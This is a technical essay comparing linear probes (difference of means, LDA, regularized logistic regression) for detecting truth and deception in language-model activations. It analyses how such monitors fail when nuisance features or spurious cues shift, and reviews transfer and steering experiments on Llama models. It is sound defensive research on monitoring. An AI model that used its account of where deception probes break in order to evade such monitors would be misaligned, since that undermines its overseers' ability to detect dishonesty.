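Two features of this study limit what it implies for probes. The logarithmic rate requires, roughly, that a fixed share of the dimensions carry information about the label, which may not hold for a concept that occupies a few directions among thousands. More importantly, the study's logistic regression had no penalty, and when multiple boundaries separated the training examples perfectly, the program chose one at random. Probes aren't trained that way. A heavy L2 penalty brings logistic regression close to the difference of means, which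 can give it much of the simple rule's speed.

Efron found a much smaller difference between logistic regression and LDA with a full covariance matrix. Ng and Jordan explain that this is because both methods need a number of examples proportional to D.

### LDA with more dimensions than examples

When Σ has no inverse, LDA can use the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse instead, which inverts Σ in the directions where the training examples vary within their classes and gives all other directions zero weight. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, showed that the worst-case error of this version rises to 50%, no better than guessing, when the number of dimensions grows much faster than the number of examples. The worst-case error of the independence rule stays below 50% as long as log D remains small compared with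 n and the correlations between dimensions are not too strong.

Their proof uses a case in which every dimension has the same variance and none are correlated, so LDA has nothing useful to learn from the covariance. The pseudo-inverse still confines the probe to the few directions in which the examples happen to vary. With 450 examples in 3,584 dimensions, split evenly between the two classes, the data span 448 dimensions after the class averages are subtracted, one eighth of the total. A random eighth of the dimensions contains about one eighth of δ's squared length, so LDA discards about seven eighths of it.

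If each dimension has a variance of 1 and Δ is 3, a probe that used the true δ would have an AUROC of 0.98. With few training examples, the estimated difference of means is δ plus a large random error. The error's squared length is about 4D/n = 32, while δ's is 9. This lowers d′ to 9/√(9 + 32) = 1.41 and the AUROC to 0.84. For LDA with the pseudo-inverse, d′ is at most about 0.50 and the AUROC at most 0.64.

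Bickel and Levina's rule partly avoids that first problem. They assume that the dimensions have a known order in which the class averages approach zero, and they shrink the estimated averages accordingly. A plain difference of means doesn't do this shrinking, and a model's activation dimensions have no natural order, so their guarantee doesn't fully apply to probes.

Strong correlations are the other weak point of simple rules. Bickel and Levina use an inequality that also applies to the difference of means. If K is the ratio between the largest and smallest variance that Σ has along any direction, the difference of means keeps at least

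2√K/(1 + K)

of the best possible separation Δ. In the two-dimensional example, the variance is 5 along the diagonal and 1 across it, so the guarantee is 75%. The difference of means gets exactly that (1.15 against 1.55), because δ lies halfway between the two directions, which is the worst place for it.

The guarantee weakens quickly as K grows. If each pair of 3,584 equally variable dimensions has a correlation of just 0.1, K is about 400 and the guarantee is only 10% of the best separation. The independence rule's worst-case error also rises toward 50% as dimensions with correlations of this kind are added. The rule often does better on real data than in the worst case. For gene measurements from leukaemia patients, Bickel and Levina calculated K from correlations as about 30, which guarantees only 35% of the best separation, yet the independence rule did much better there than LDA.

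When test data match training data, the best choice of probe depends on Σ. If the variation within classes is spread thinly over many directions, a small sample isn't enough to estimate it, and trying to correct for it makes the probe worse. If a few nuisance features dominate, even a few hundred examples are enough to identify them clearly, and a probe that ignores them loses most of the signal.

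### Between difference of means and LDA

Shrinkage allows a compromise. Σ can be broken down into perpendicular directions, each with its own variance s, and δ into the parts that lie along them. Most of the estimators differ only in the number by which they multiply each part:

| Estimator | Multiplier for a direction with variance s |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1 |
| LDA | 1/s |
| LDA with shrinkage | 1/((1 − α)s + αv) |
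| Least squares with an L2 penalty | 1/(s + λ) |
| LDA after a PCA filter | About 1/s if the filter keeps the direction, otherwise 0 |

In the example, LDA's multiplier for the direction with variance 1 is five times its multiplier for the direction with variance 5. The ratio is two for shrinkage with α = 0.5 and one for the difference of means.

Shrinkage has its largest effect on directions in which the training examples don't vary within a class. The pseudo-inverse multiplies the components of δ in these directions by 0, while shrinkage multiplies them by 1/(αv), its largest multiplier. In the calculation with 450 examples, a tiny α puts nearly all the weight on the seven eighths of δ that the pseudo-inverse discards, which raises the AUROC from at most 0.64 to 0.82. The difference of means (α = 1) still does slightly better, at 0.84, as expected when there are no correlations to correct.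 The very poor result is therefore specific to the pseudo-inverse, and a study in which "LDA" fails may mainly have tested the effect of using it.

Jerome Friedman proposed this kind of shrinkage for discriminant analysis in 1989 and chose its strength by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out part of the training data. In 2004 Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula that computes α directly from the data. The formula is designed to estimate Σ as accurately as possible, which isn't quite the same as making the classifier as accurate as possible. Neither method accounts for data from a new source. Bickel and Levina suggest another compromise that keeps only the correlations between neighbouring dimensions. It suits time series and image textures, but the order of activation dimensions is arbitrary.

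Least squares fits w·x + b to labels of +1 and −1 by minimizing the squared errors. Lee and Wang note that without a penalty, the resulting direction is the same as LDA's. With equally common classes and an L2 penalty of λ‖w‖², the direction becomes (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, which is the same as that of LDA with shrinkage when λ = αv/(1 − α). In the example, α = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 3.

Logistic regression follows a similar path, though only its heavy-penalty end, the difference of means, has such a simple formula. With equally common classes and every probability close to ½, each example pulls w towards its activation or pushes it away with a strength of ½, so the average pull is ¼δ. The penalty pulls back with 2λw, and the two balance at

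w = δ/(8λ).

A heavier penalty shortens w without turning it. Unequal classes change only the constant, provided that the penalty doesn't apply to the offset b.

Standardizing the activations changes which probe a heavy penalty produces. The probe is still a difference of means in standardized coordinates, but converting its weights back to raw activations divides each δⱼ by the variance of dimension j. This is nearly the independence rule. It would match exactly if the variances were those within a class, but standardizing normally uses the variance of all the examples. Suppose two uncorrelated dimensions both differ by 1 between the classes, but one has a standard deviation of 10 and the other of 1. With a heavy penalty, a probe trained on raw activations weights them equally and has a d′ of 0.2, while one trained on standardized activations has a d′ of about 1.0.

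As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the fit on separable data approaches the maximum-margin separator. This happens because, as w grows, the loss on a correctly classified example becomes roughly e^(−m), where m is its score's distance from the threshold. If two examples have distances of 1 and 2, making w ten times longer changes these to 10 and 20, and the nearer example then contributes about 22,000 times as much loss.

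Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, converges to this maximum-margin direction even though the loss has no explicit margin term. Convergence is extremely slow. The remaining gap shrinks roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the gap left after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. With balanced classes and zero initial weights, the first step is along δ, the difference of means. An unpenalized probe stopped after a few hundred steps is therefore somewhere between δ and the maximum-margin direction, and stopping early acts as a hidden penalty.

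### Where activations strain the assumptions

Equal covariance is the least worrying of the assumptions, at least for ranking. If lies and honest answers are both Gaussian but have different covariances, Σ⁺ and Σ⁻, the difference between a random lie's score and a random honest answer's score has mean w·δ and variance wᵀ(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)w. The direction with the highest AUROC is therefore (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)⁻¹δ, which is what LDA computes if it weights both classes equally. Lee and Wang examined a case in which one class's covariance was up to four times the other's. LDA, logistic regression and the support vector machine all converged to the same direction, and their error rates differed only because their thresholds did.

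The best direction for a monitor with a fixed false-alarm rate can differ from the one with the highest AUROC. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average honest score, so the best direction usually depends more on the spread of scores for honest answers than on the spread for lies. *Classification into two Multivariate Normal Distributions with Different Covariance Matrices* (Anderson and Bahadur, 1962) shows how to construct the linear rule that minimizes one kind of error for a given rate of the other.

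The assumption that each class is Gaussian is more doubtful. When Marks and Tegmark plotted activations at a statement's last word, they sometimes saw clusters for particular words, such as one for statements ending in "China", whether true or false. In LLaMA-2-7B, comparisons between numbers clustered by whether they contained words such as "eighty". The LDA direction still has the highest d′ for such data, because that result doesn't require Gaussian classes. But d′ no longer determines the AUROC or the error rate, and logistic regression may converge to a different direction even with unlimited data.

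The assumption that examples are independent fails most clearly. Marks and Tegmark's 1,980 statements of the form "x is larger than y" use only 45 different numbers, so each number appears in 88 statements. Their city dataset contains one true and one false statement about every city. Both datasets therefore hold less information than the same number of independent statements would, and every sample-size result above is too optimistic if n is the number of statements.

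The same overlap affects held-out tests. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset, so nearly every number in the held-out comparisons also occurs in the training ones. Fitting quirks of those 45 numbers therefore raises a probe's score on the held-out fifth. Choosing α or λ by such a test is likely to give too little regularization for statements about anything else. Holding out every statement that mentions certain numbers or cities would give a more accurate estimate of how well the probe generalizes.

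## What theory predicts when the data change

A probe's direction w stays fixed after training, but the activations it scores may come from a different source. Let δ′ be the difference between the class averages in the new data and Σ′ the new within-class covariance. The separation of the old direction is then

d′ = w·δ′ / √(wᵀΣ′w).

If the new classes follow bell curves, the AUROC is still Φ(d′/√2). A nuisance feature that varies in a new way changes Σ′ and therefore the denominator of d′, while a spurious feature that no longer correlates with the label changes δ′ and therefore the numerator. LDA and the difference of means respond differently to these two changes.

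### When only the nuisance changes

In the earlier example of truth and statement length, δ is (2, 0) and length raises both numbers. The LDA direction (3, −2) uses the second number to subtract most of the effect of length from the first. Suppose that in the new data longer statements still raise the first number but lower the second. Truth has the same effect as before, so δ′ = δ, and each number still has a variance of 3. Only the covariance changes sign:

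Σ′ = [[3, −2], [−2, 3]].

LDA's correction now increases the effect of length on its score. One unit of length used to change the score by 3 − 2 = 1 and now changes it by 3 + 2 = 5, almost as much as the gap of 6 between true and false statements. LDA's d′ falls from 1.55 to 0.76 and its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.70. The difference of means doesn't use the second number, so its AUROC stays at 0.79.

A complete reversal is an extreme case. If the covariance between the two numbers is c instead of 2, LDA's d′ is 6/√(39 − 12c). This is higher than the d′ of the difference of means whenever c is greater than 1, so LDA does better as long as more than half of the covariance it learned remains.

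Other changes in the same nuisance give quite different rankings. The table shows the AUROC of four probes, all trained on the original data:

| Effect of length in the new data | Difference of means | LDA with shrinkage (α = 0.5) | LDA | Top principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Same direction, ten times the variance | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
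| None, because all statements are equally long | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Opposite effect on the second number | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

When length varies more but affects the activations in the same way, LDA's lead doubles. When length stops varying, LDA loses its lead because it still uses the second number, which now adds only noise. The principal component scores 0.86 in the last row by luck. Its positive weight on the second number added to the effect of length in training, and happens to cancel that effect once it reverses. The estimators can therefore rank in almost any order on a single new dataset.

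Changes in nuisance features can still hurt the difference of means. It avoided the reversal only because the variance along δ stayed the same. It has a more general advantage against nuisance features that were absent from training. A new feature that adds variance τ along a unit vector f adds τ(w·f)² to the variance of the scores. If f is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected increase is proportional to the squared length of w. For a given gap w·δ, that length is smallest when w points along δ, as the difference of means does.

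Any other probe picks up 1/c² times as much of this unfamiliar noise, where c is the cosine similarity between w and δ. In the example, c is 0.83 for LDA, so the factor is 1.4. If c were 0.1, the factor would be 100. Calculating this factor requires only the training data, which makes it an easy way to see how much an LDA or logistic regression probe depends on the old nuisance features behaving as before.

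### When a misleading cue reverses

Length was unrelated to the label in training. Now suppose the first number reflects whether an answer is deceptive, and the second whether the prompt told the model to deceive. If every deceptive answer in training follows such an instruction and no honest answer does, both numbers differ between the classes, and δ might be (2, 2). A hard test would contain lies told without an instruction and honest answers given despite one. The instruction would then predict the wrong label, giving δ′ = (2, −2).

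Let the noise in the two numbers be independent, with a variance of 1 for the concept. The result depends on how noisy the cue is. In the table, a clean cue has a variance of 0.25 and a noisy cue has a variance of 4:

| Probe | Clean cue, training data | Clean cue, reversed | Noisy cue, training data | Noisy cue, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Difference of means | 0.994 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
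| Top principal component | 0.988 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Concept alone, (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

LDA divides each component of δ by its variance. With the clean cue, the LDA direction is (1, 4), so it relies mostly on the instruction. After the reversal, the gap is 2 − 8 = −6, and honest answers nearly always score above lies. With the noisy cue, the direction is (4, 1), and the gap after the reversal is 8 − 2 = 6. The difference of means weights both numbers equally, so their contributions cancel after the reversal in both cases. The principal component favours whichever number varies more, so it does the opposite of LDA.

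With the clean cue, the probes' order by AUROC on the training data is exactly the opposite of their order after the reversal. The probe that scores 0.999 on the training data is the worst after the reversal, and the one that scores 0.92 is the best. Choosing an estimator by its performance on held-out training examples would therefore select the worst probe.

A simple rule determines when each probe fails. Let the concept contribute a gap of a and the cue a gap of b in training, with noise variances s and t. After the cue reverses, the gap between the average scores is

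a²/s − b²/t for LDA, and a² − b² for the difference of means.

After the cue reverses, LDA still ranks lies above honest answers if the concept separated the training classes better than the cue did, relative to noise. The difference of means does so if the concept changed the activations more than the cue did, regardless of noise. Its AUROC is 0.50 in both cases because they give the concept and the cue equal gaps, but it can be lower. If the noisy cue had twice the gap and twice the standard deviation, the AUROC would fall to 0.30 for the difference of means and would still be 0.83 for LDA.

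Published models of spurious features contain the same quantities. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a Gaussian model in which the spurious feature changes sign between an easy and a hard subgroup. The best direction is (μₛ, μ_c) for the easy subgroup and (−μₛ, μ_c) for the hard one, where μₛ and μ_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. Using the easy subgroup's direction on the hard one gives a gap proportional to μ_c² − μₛ². *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) uses the same difference of squares to measure the strength of the core features relative to the spurious ones. Both models assume equal noise in every direction. Under that assumption, LDA and the difference of means give the same direction, so these models can't help to choose between the two methods.

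*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) simulates core and spurious features with different noise levels. The key quantity is the core feature's noise variance divided by the spurious feature's, which is 4 for the clean cue above and ¼ for the noisy one. When this ratio is higher, models with more parameters than examples tend to rely more on the spurious feature. Most probes also have more weights than training examples, so this supports the prediction that a clean cue is more dangerous than a noisy one.

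A cue may also disappear, so that δ′ = (2, 0) and the second number contains only noise. The difference of means then has an AUROC of 0.90 if the cue was clean and 0.74 if it was noisy. LDA has an AUROC of 0.74 if the cue was clean and 0.90 if it was noisy.

So neither LDA nor the difference of means is better in general. With a nuisance feature, the better choice depends on whether the feature still affects the activations in the same way. A spurious cue hurts LDA if it was cleaner than the concept, and hurts the difference of means if it had a larger gap. Some cues are probably clean, such as a fixed phrase in a prompt, which is either present or absent, while deceptive intent may take many forms. This is a reason to expect LDA and lightly regularized logistic regression to do worse when such a phrase misleads.

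A few counterexamples in the training data can matter more than the choice of estimator. Suppose the clean cue points the wrong way in 10% of training examples. The gap between the cue's class means shrinks from 2 to 1.6, and its within-class variance rises from 0.25 to 0.61. On fully reversed data, AUROC rises from 0.03 to 0.36 for LDA and from 0.50 to 0.60 for the difference of means. With 20% counterexamples, AUROC is 0.67 for LDA and 0.71 for the difference of means. LDA gains more because its weight on the cue falls with both the smaller gap and the higher variance, while the difference of means depends only on the gap.

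### Regularization as insurance

The earlier argument for shrinkage was that a small sample gives a poor estimate of Σ. A similar argument applies when the estimate is good but the new data may have a different covariance. In *Robust Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, Kim, Magnani and Boyd looked for the direction with the best worst-case separation when the means and covariances can take any value in a given set. They measured separation as the squared gap between the class means divided by the sum of the class variances, which equals d′²/2. For Gaussian classes, AUROC increases with d′, so the same direction also has the best worst-case AUROC.

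Suppose the means are known and the new covariance may be any matrix within a distance ε of Σ. The distance here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. For a given w, the worst such matrix puts all the extra variance along w itself, so the variance of the scores is at most

wᵀΣw + ε‖w‖² = wᵀ(Σ + εI)w.

This is the ordinary LDA problem with Σ + εI in place of Σ, and the direction with the best worst case is

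w = (Σ + εI)⁻¹δ.

Penalized least squares gives the same direction when λ = ε, so an L2 penalty protects against a change in covariance. As ε grows, this direction approaches the difference of means, which is therefore the choice when we know nothing about how the new data will vary.

Protecting a probe against changes in the data makes it perform worse when the data stay the same. The reversal in the length example moved Σ by a distance of 5.7. With ε set to that value, the protected probe's AUROC on data like the training data is 0.83, compared with 0.86 for LDA. After the reversal, it is 0.76, compared with 0.70 for LDA. The worst-case AUROCs over all changes of that size are much closer, at 0.689 for the protected probe, 0.685 for the difference of means and 0.674 for LDA.

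Kim and colleagues' method also allows for uncertain means. If δ′ may lie anywhere within a distance r of δ, the answer has the same form with a larger ε. The method requires r to be smaller than the length of δ, because otherwise the possible values would include δ′ = 0, where the classes have the same average and no direction can separate them. In the cue example, δ has a length of 2.8 and the reversal moves it by 4, so the method can't cover the reversal.

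Increasing the penalty in that example moves the AUROC toward 0.50 from either side. With λ = 1, it rises from 0.03 to 0.25 for the clean cue and falls from 0.83 to 0.75 for the noisy one. So regularization protects against changed nuisance features, but it reduces the damage from a reversed cue only when the cue is clean, and increases it when the cue is noisy.

More specific knowledge helps far more. If a researcher knew that only the second entry of δ could change, to any value from −2 to 2, the robust direction would be (1, 0). This probe gives the cue zero weight and has an AUROC of 0.92 in every column of the table. To set up the problem this way, the researcher must already know the cue's direction.

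Kim and colleagues tested their method on two standard datasets, one of sonar signals (208 examples in 60 dimensions) and one of radar signals (351 examples in 34 dimensions). They split each dataset at random 100 times for every training size. The robust version did substantially better than ordinary LDA with small training sets, but the difference disappeared as the training sets grew. The test examples came from the same source as the training examples, and they chose how much uncertainty to allow for by resampling the training set. The experiment therefore shows that the method protects against estimation error, but it doesn't test whether the method protects against data from a new source, where the right ε can't be chosen from the training set.

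The formula also assumes that extra variance is equally likely in every direction, and standardizing the activations changes what this means.

### What erasing a concept requires

Two other theoretical results single out δ rather than Σ⁻¹δ. They concern removing and changing concepts, so their implications for detection need some care.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can get no information about a concept from a set of activations if and only if all classes have the same average activation. With a convex loss such as that of logistic regression, variation in the scores within a class can never lower the average loss, so a classifier does no better on the real examples than it would if every example sat at its class average. If those averages are equal, it can't beat a constant guess, which proves the "if" half of the result.

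A linear map therefore erases a two-class concept only if it sends δ to zero. In the length example, removing the LDA direction, (3, −2), from the activations is not enough, because a new probe trained afterwards still has an AUROC of 0.64. Removing the direction of δ, (1, 0), leaves only the second number, which has the same average for true and false statements, and a new probe then has an AUROC of 0.50.

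The theorem describes what remains after δ is removed, so it doesn't show that δ is the best direction for detection. A detector can use all the available information. LDA, for example, improves on δ by also using the second number, which is useless on its own.

The erasing map in *LEACE* in fact uses both directions. Among all linear maps that erase the concept, it changes the activations least. For two classes it replaces x with

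x − δ (w·(x − m)) / (w·δ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ

and m is the average of all activations. It thus measures the concept with the LDA probe and subtracts the corresponding amount of δ.

Nora Belrose extended this work to steering in a blog post for EleutherAI, a research organization. In her setup, a model uses unknown weights β to compute its own version of a concept from its activations, which may differ from the human labellers' version. The only assumption is that β predicts the human labels better than a constant guess does, which implies that β has a positive dot product with δ. Adding a vector u to an activation changes the computed value by β·u. If u has any component perpendicular to δ, some permitted β has a large enough weight opposite to that component to move the value in the wrong direction. Only steering along δ is certain to move the value in the right direction for every permitted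 β.

Detection swaps the known and unknown parts, because the researcher chooses the reading direction w but does not know the new difference δ′. By the same reasoning, if all that is known about δ′ is that its inner product with δ is positive, the difference of means is the only probe certain to give positive examples a higher average score than negative ones.

This argument favors the difference of means, but it depends entirely on the assumption. In the cue example δ and δ′ are perpendicular, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The theory also gives no reason to prefer the first assumption to the alternative that δ′ has a positive product with Σ⁻¹δ, which would make LDA the only safe choice. Even when the guarantee applies, it covers only the sign of the gap, and a positive gap can still be too small to detect anything. EleutherAI's post mentions experiments in which the difference of means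 detected concepts robustly after a change of data, but it leaves the explanation to future work.

### Patterns and filters

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the way the signal appears across the sensors a pattern. The filter corresponds to the direction that best detects a concept, and the pattern to the direction that locates it. If one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with a heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

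Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data gives the pattern. With two classes, the pattern is the difference of means and the filter is the LDA direction. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply the same terms to language and vision models.

Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each with 64 sensors and 1,000 measurements. The signal and a strong distractor had the same patterns in every dataset, but the remaining noise had a new random covariance each time. The patterns they recovered from logistic regression had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. The filters' correlations with it were lower, at 0.44 without a penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty, and the filters varied much more between datasets. The L2 result fits the earlier theory that a heavier penalty moves a probe towards the difference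 of means.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found a similar trade-off in image-recognition networks. They added artificial features to images, such as a timestamp on pictures of skin lesions, to measure how each feature changed the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction of this change than a linear classifier was. The classifier, however, was better at separating images with the feature from images without it.

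These results suggest that δ is the part of a probe most likely to transfer when only the nuisance features change. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, the pattern stayed the same between datasets while the noise changed. But they never applied a filter fitted on one dataset to another, so the simulation doesn't show how much worse detection would get.

The argument also requires δ to be the concept's pattern alone. Fel and colleagues assume that the concept varies independently of everything else in the examples used to estimate its direction, as it would in a balanced set of contrast pairs. A spurious cue violates this assumption, and δ then also contains the cue's pattern. Haufe and colleagues warn that neither patterns nor filters can separate processes that always occur together.

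When δ is sound, the plain difference of means still isn't the best probe for new data. Haufe and colleagues point out that a pattern from one dataset can be combined with the covariance of another:

w = Σ′⁻¹δ.

After the reversal in the length example, this gives (3, 2), which restores the AUROC to 0.86. If δ is unchanged, the method needs no new labels, because the covariance of all the new activations gives the same direction as the within-class covariance. A deployed monitor processes plenty of unlabelled text, so it may be easy to collect enough data to estimate Σ′. But the method can't correct a δ that contains a cue. In the clean-cue example, the within-class covariance is the same in both datasets, so the method reproduces the old LDA probe and its AUROC of 0.03.

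## Transfer experiments on true and false statements

Simple factual statements make a good first test of these predictions because a researcher can change the topic or grammar and still be sure whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark used them to compare probes on the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. Those models are much less capable than the best current models, but later studies reused the datasets and the name "mass-mean probing" for the difference of means.

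Eight of their datasets contain statements built from templates: statements about the locations of cities, statements about the meanings of Spanish words, negations of both, comparisons of numbers with "larger than" or "smaller than", and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". Three more, taken from earlier work, contain less tidy claims such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which counts as true.

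Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on one dataset, or on a dataset and its opposite, and tested it on the others. They tried logistic regression, the difference of means, and contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues that uses no labels. It searches for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, with a penalty for giving both 50%.

### Larger models narrow the differences

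The difference of means did worse than the other two methods on the 7B model, but about as well on the 13B and 70B models. Every method transferred better in the larger models. At 13B and 70B, every probe trained on both kinds of number comparison labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, although arithmetic has little in common with vocabulary.

Because Marks and Tegmark used LDA only in-distribution, these results contain no evidence on how it transfers.

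Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found a similar convergence across eight Llama models. They trained four probes (logistic regression, the difference of means, a linear support vector machine and a small nonlinear network) on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes failed on all six topics in both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the differences between probes were negligible.

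"Success" here meant an AUROC above 0.5, which is only better than chance. Estimators are also likely to score about the same when the model separates true from false statements very clearly. If the best direction had a d′ of 6, a direction with half that separation would still have an AUROC of 0.98. Similar scores on easy statements are therefore weak evidence that the estimators are equally good on harder data.

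Differences between probes reappeared when Bao and colleagues moved from statements to questions. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short-answer trivia questions (TriviaQA). The support vector machine was best at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and its probabilities were the most reliable. An extra step that converted its scores into probabilities may explain the reliability, but it should barely affect how the probe ranks answers. Because a support vector machine is fitted to leave a wide margin between the two classes rather than to follow the line between their averages, this result counts slightly against the difference of means.

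In the same experiment, probes trained on simple statements generally had higher AUROCs on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. Clean training data seem to have helped more than training data in the same format as the test questions.

### Statements and their opposites

A model may represent both whether a statement is true and how closely the things it mentions are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, whether the statement is "Beijing is in China", which is true, or "Beijing is not in China", which is false. Suppose an activation has one number for truth and another for association, and both contribute equally. Then δ is (2, 2) for plain statements and (2, −2) for negated ones, as in the earlier example of a cue that reverses. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements averages these to (2, 0), so the difference of means no longer includes association.

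Marks and Tegmark suggested this kind of explanation after plotting the activations on their top two principal components. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions in the 13B model, but along a common direction in the 70B model.

Adding opposite statements to the training data improved average transfer. For cities, most of the gain came on negated Spanish translations, so the probe mainly became better at handling "not". Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even though the other datasets are built very differently.

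However, Marks wrote in a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?* that adding negations to the training set usually made transfer to plain statements a bit worse in the 13B model. This makes sense if association helps a probe wherever it correlates with truth, because training on the mixed set removes that help.

The difference of means did poorly on the 70B model when trained on statements about cities and their negations, a result that remains unexplained. Mixing the two kinds of statements removes association from δ but not from the activations. If association isn't perpendicular to truth, it could still distort the scores, and the difference of means can't correct for it. This might explain the poor result, but Marks and Tegmark did not test it.

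A truth probe might also detect how probable a statement is rather than whether it is true. Under the 70B model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.95 for Spanish translations, −0.89 for their negations, and −0.63 for negated statements about cities. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

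As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 nonfactual texts that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. Truth probes that succeed on negated statements must therefore use something other than probability. The control doesn't rule out that they detect a property closely related to truth, such as being commonly believed.

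### Steering well and detecting well

This study's strongest result for the difference of means comes from a steering experiment. Marks and Tegmark showed the model a few Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a new one to label. While the model processed the new translation, they added a probe's direction to the model's activations if the translation was false, or subtracted it if it was true.

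They measured the effect as a share of the normal difference between true and false statements. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones. An intervention that raises the false ones to 0.1 has covered half the distance, so its effect is 0.5. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does genuinely true ones. In each cell below, the first number is the effect of pushing false statements towards true, and the second is the effect of pushing true statements towards false:

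| Training data | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference of means, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Difference of means, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
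| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the average effect over the four truth datasets and both directions of change was 0.24 for logistic regression and 0.72 for the difference of means. In the 70B model, the averages were much closer, at about 0.79 and 0.83.

Part of the gap may come from how far each probe moved the activations. Marks and Tegmark scaled every direction so that adding it to the average false activation gave the same score as the average true one. For a probe w, the added vector is then

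θ = w (w·δ) / ‖w‖².

The vector added to the activations has length c‖δ‖, where c is the cosine similarity between the probe direction w and the difference of means δ. Adding it moves activations only c² of the way from the false average to the true one. A logistic regression probe with a cosine of 0.5 would move them a quarter of the way, while the difference of means always moves them the whole way. A fairer test would also compare the directions at equal length.

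A direction that steers a model better doesn't necessarily detect truth better. All the truth probes had very similar accuracy on the Spanish translations, though their steering effects differed widely. In the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" training data made the difference-of-means probe more accurate on those translations but cut its steering effect from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. The direction from likely text was a poor truth detector overall, yet it steered the 13B model at 0.70 and 0.54.

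The last result makes more sense given that the steering test used only plain Spanish translations, where true statements are nearly always the probable ones. Some of the truth probes' steering success could therefore come from probability too. Successful steering along δ is good evidence that the model uses something correlated with truth, but a monitor needs that correlation to hold in new text, which only a detection test can establish.

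### Eight algorithms on 18 datasets

Wagner's 2024 study *How well do truth probes generalise?* is a much broader comparison, though it covers only one model, Llama-2-13B-chat. It compares 1,440 probes, one for each combination of eight algorithms, 18 training datasets and ten layers. Wagner trained each probe on 400 questions and tested it on up to 2,000 questions from every dataset.

The algorithms were the difference of means, LDA, logistic regression, PCA, linear artificial tomography and contrast-consistent search, plus "grouped" versions of PCA and logistic regression. The grouped versions subtract the average activation of all the answers to a question from each answer's activation, which removes what the answers have in common. The datasets included sentiment and news classification, reading comprehension, science exams and Marks and Tegmark's statements.

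Because some datasets are harder than others, Wagner reported recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset, capped at 100%. If the best probe trained on a dataset gets 90% and a probe trained on different data gets 72%, the second probe's recovered accuracy is 80%. This measure can make a weak probe look better than it is, because guessing scores above zero. On a two-way choice where the best probe trained on the dataset gets only 62.5%, random guessing gets 50%, which is also a recovered accuracy of 80%.

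At layer 13 and above, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best probe, a difference of means from layer 21 trained on questions about the category of an encyclopedia entry, recovered 92.8% on average. This is weak evidence for difference of means as a method, because one of the 1,440 probes had to come first, and those that differed from it only in algorithm, layer or dataset did nearly as well.

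The averages for each algorithm are more informative, and they varied little, except that LDA's was well below the rest. Supervised methods tended to beat unsupervised ones. Grouping helped PCA considerably, as one would expect if topic and wording otherwise dominate its top component, but it mattered less for logistic regression.

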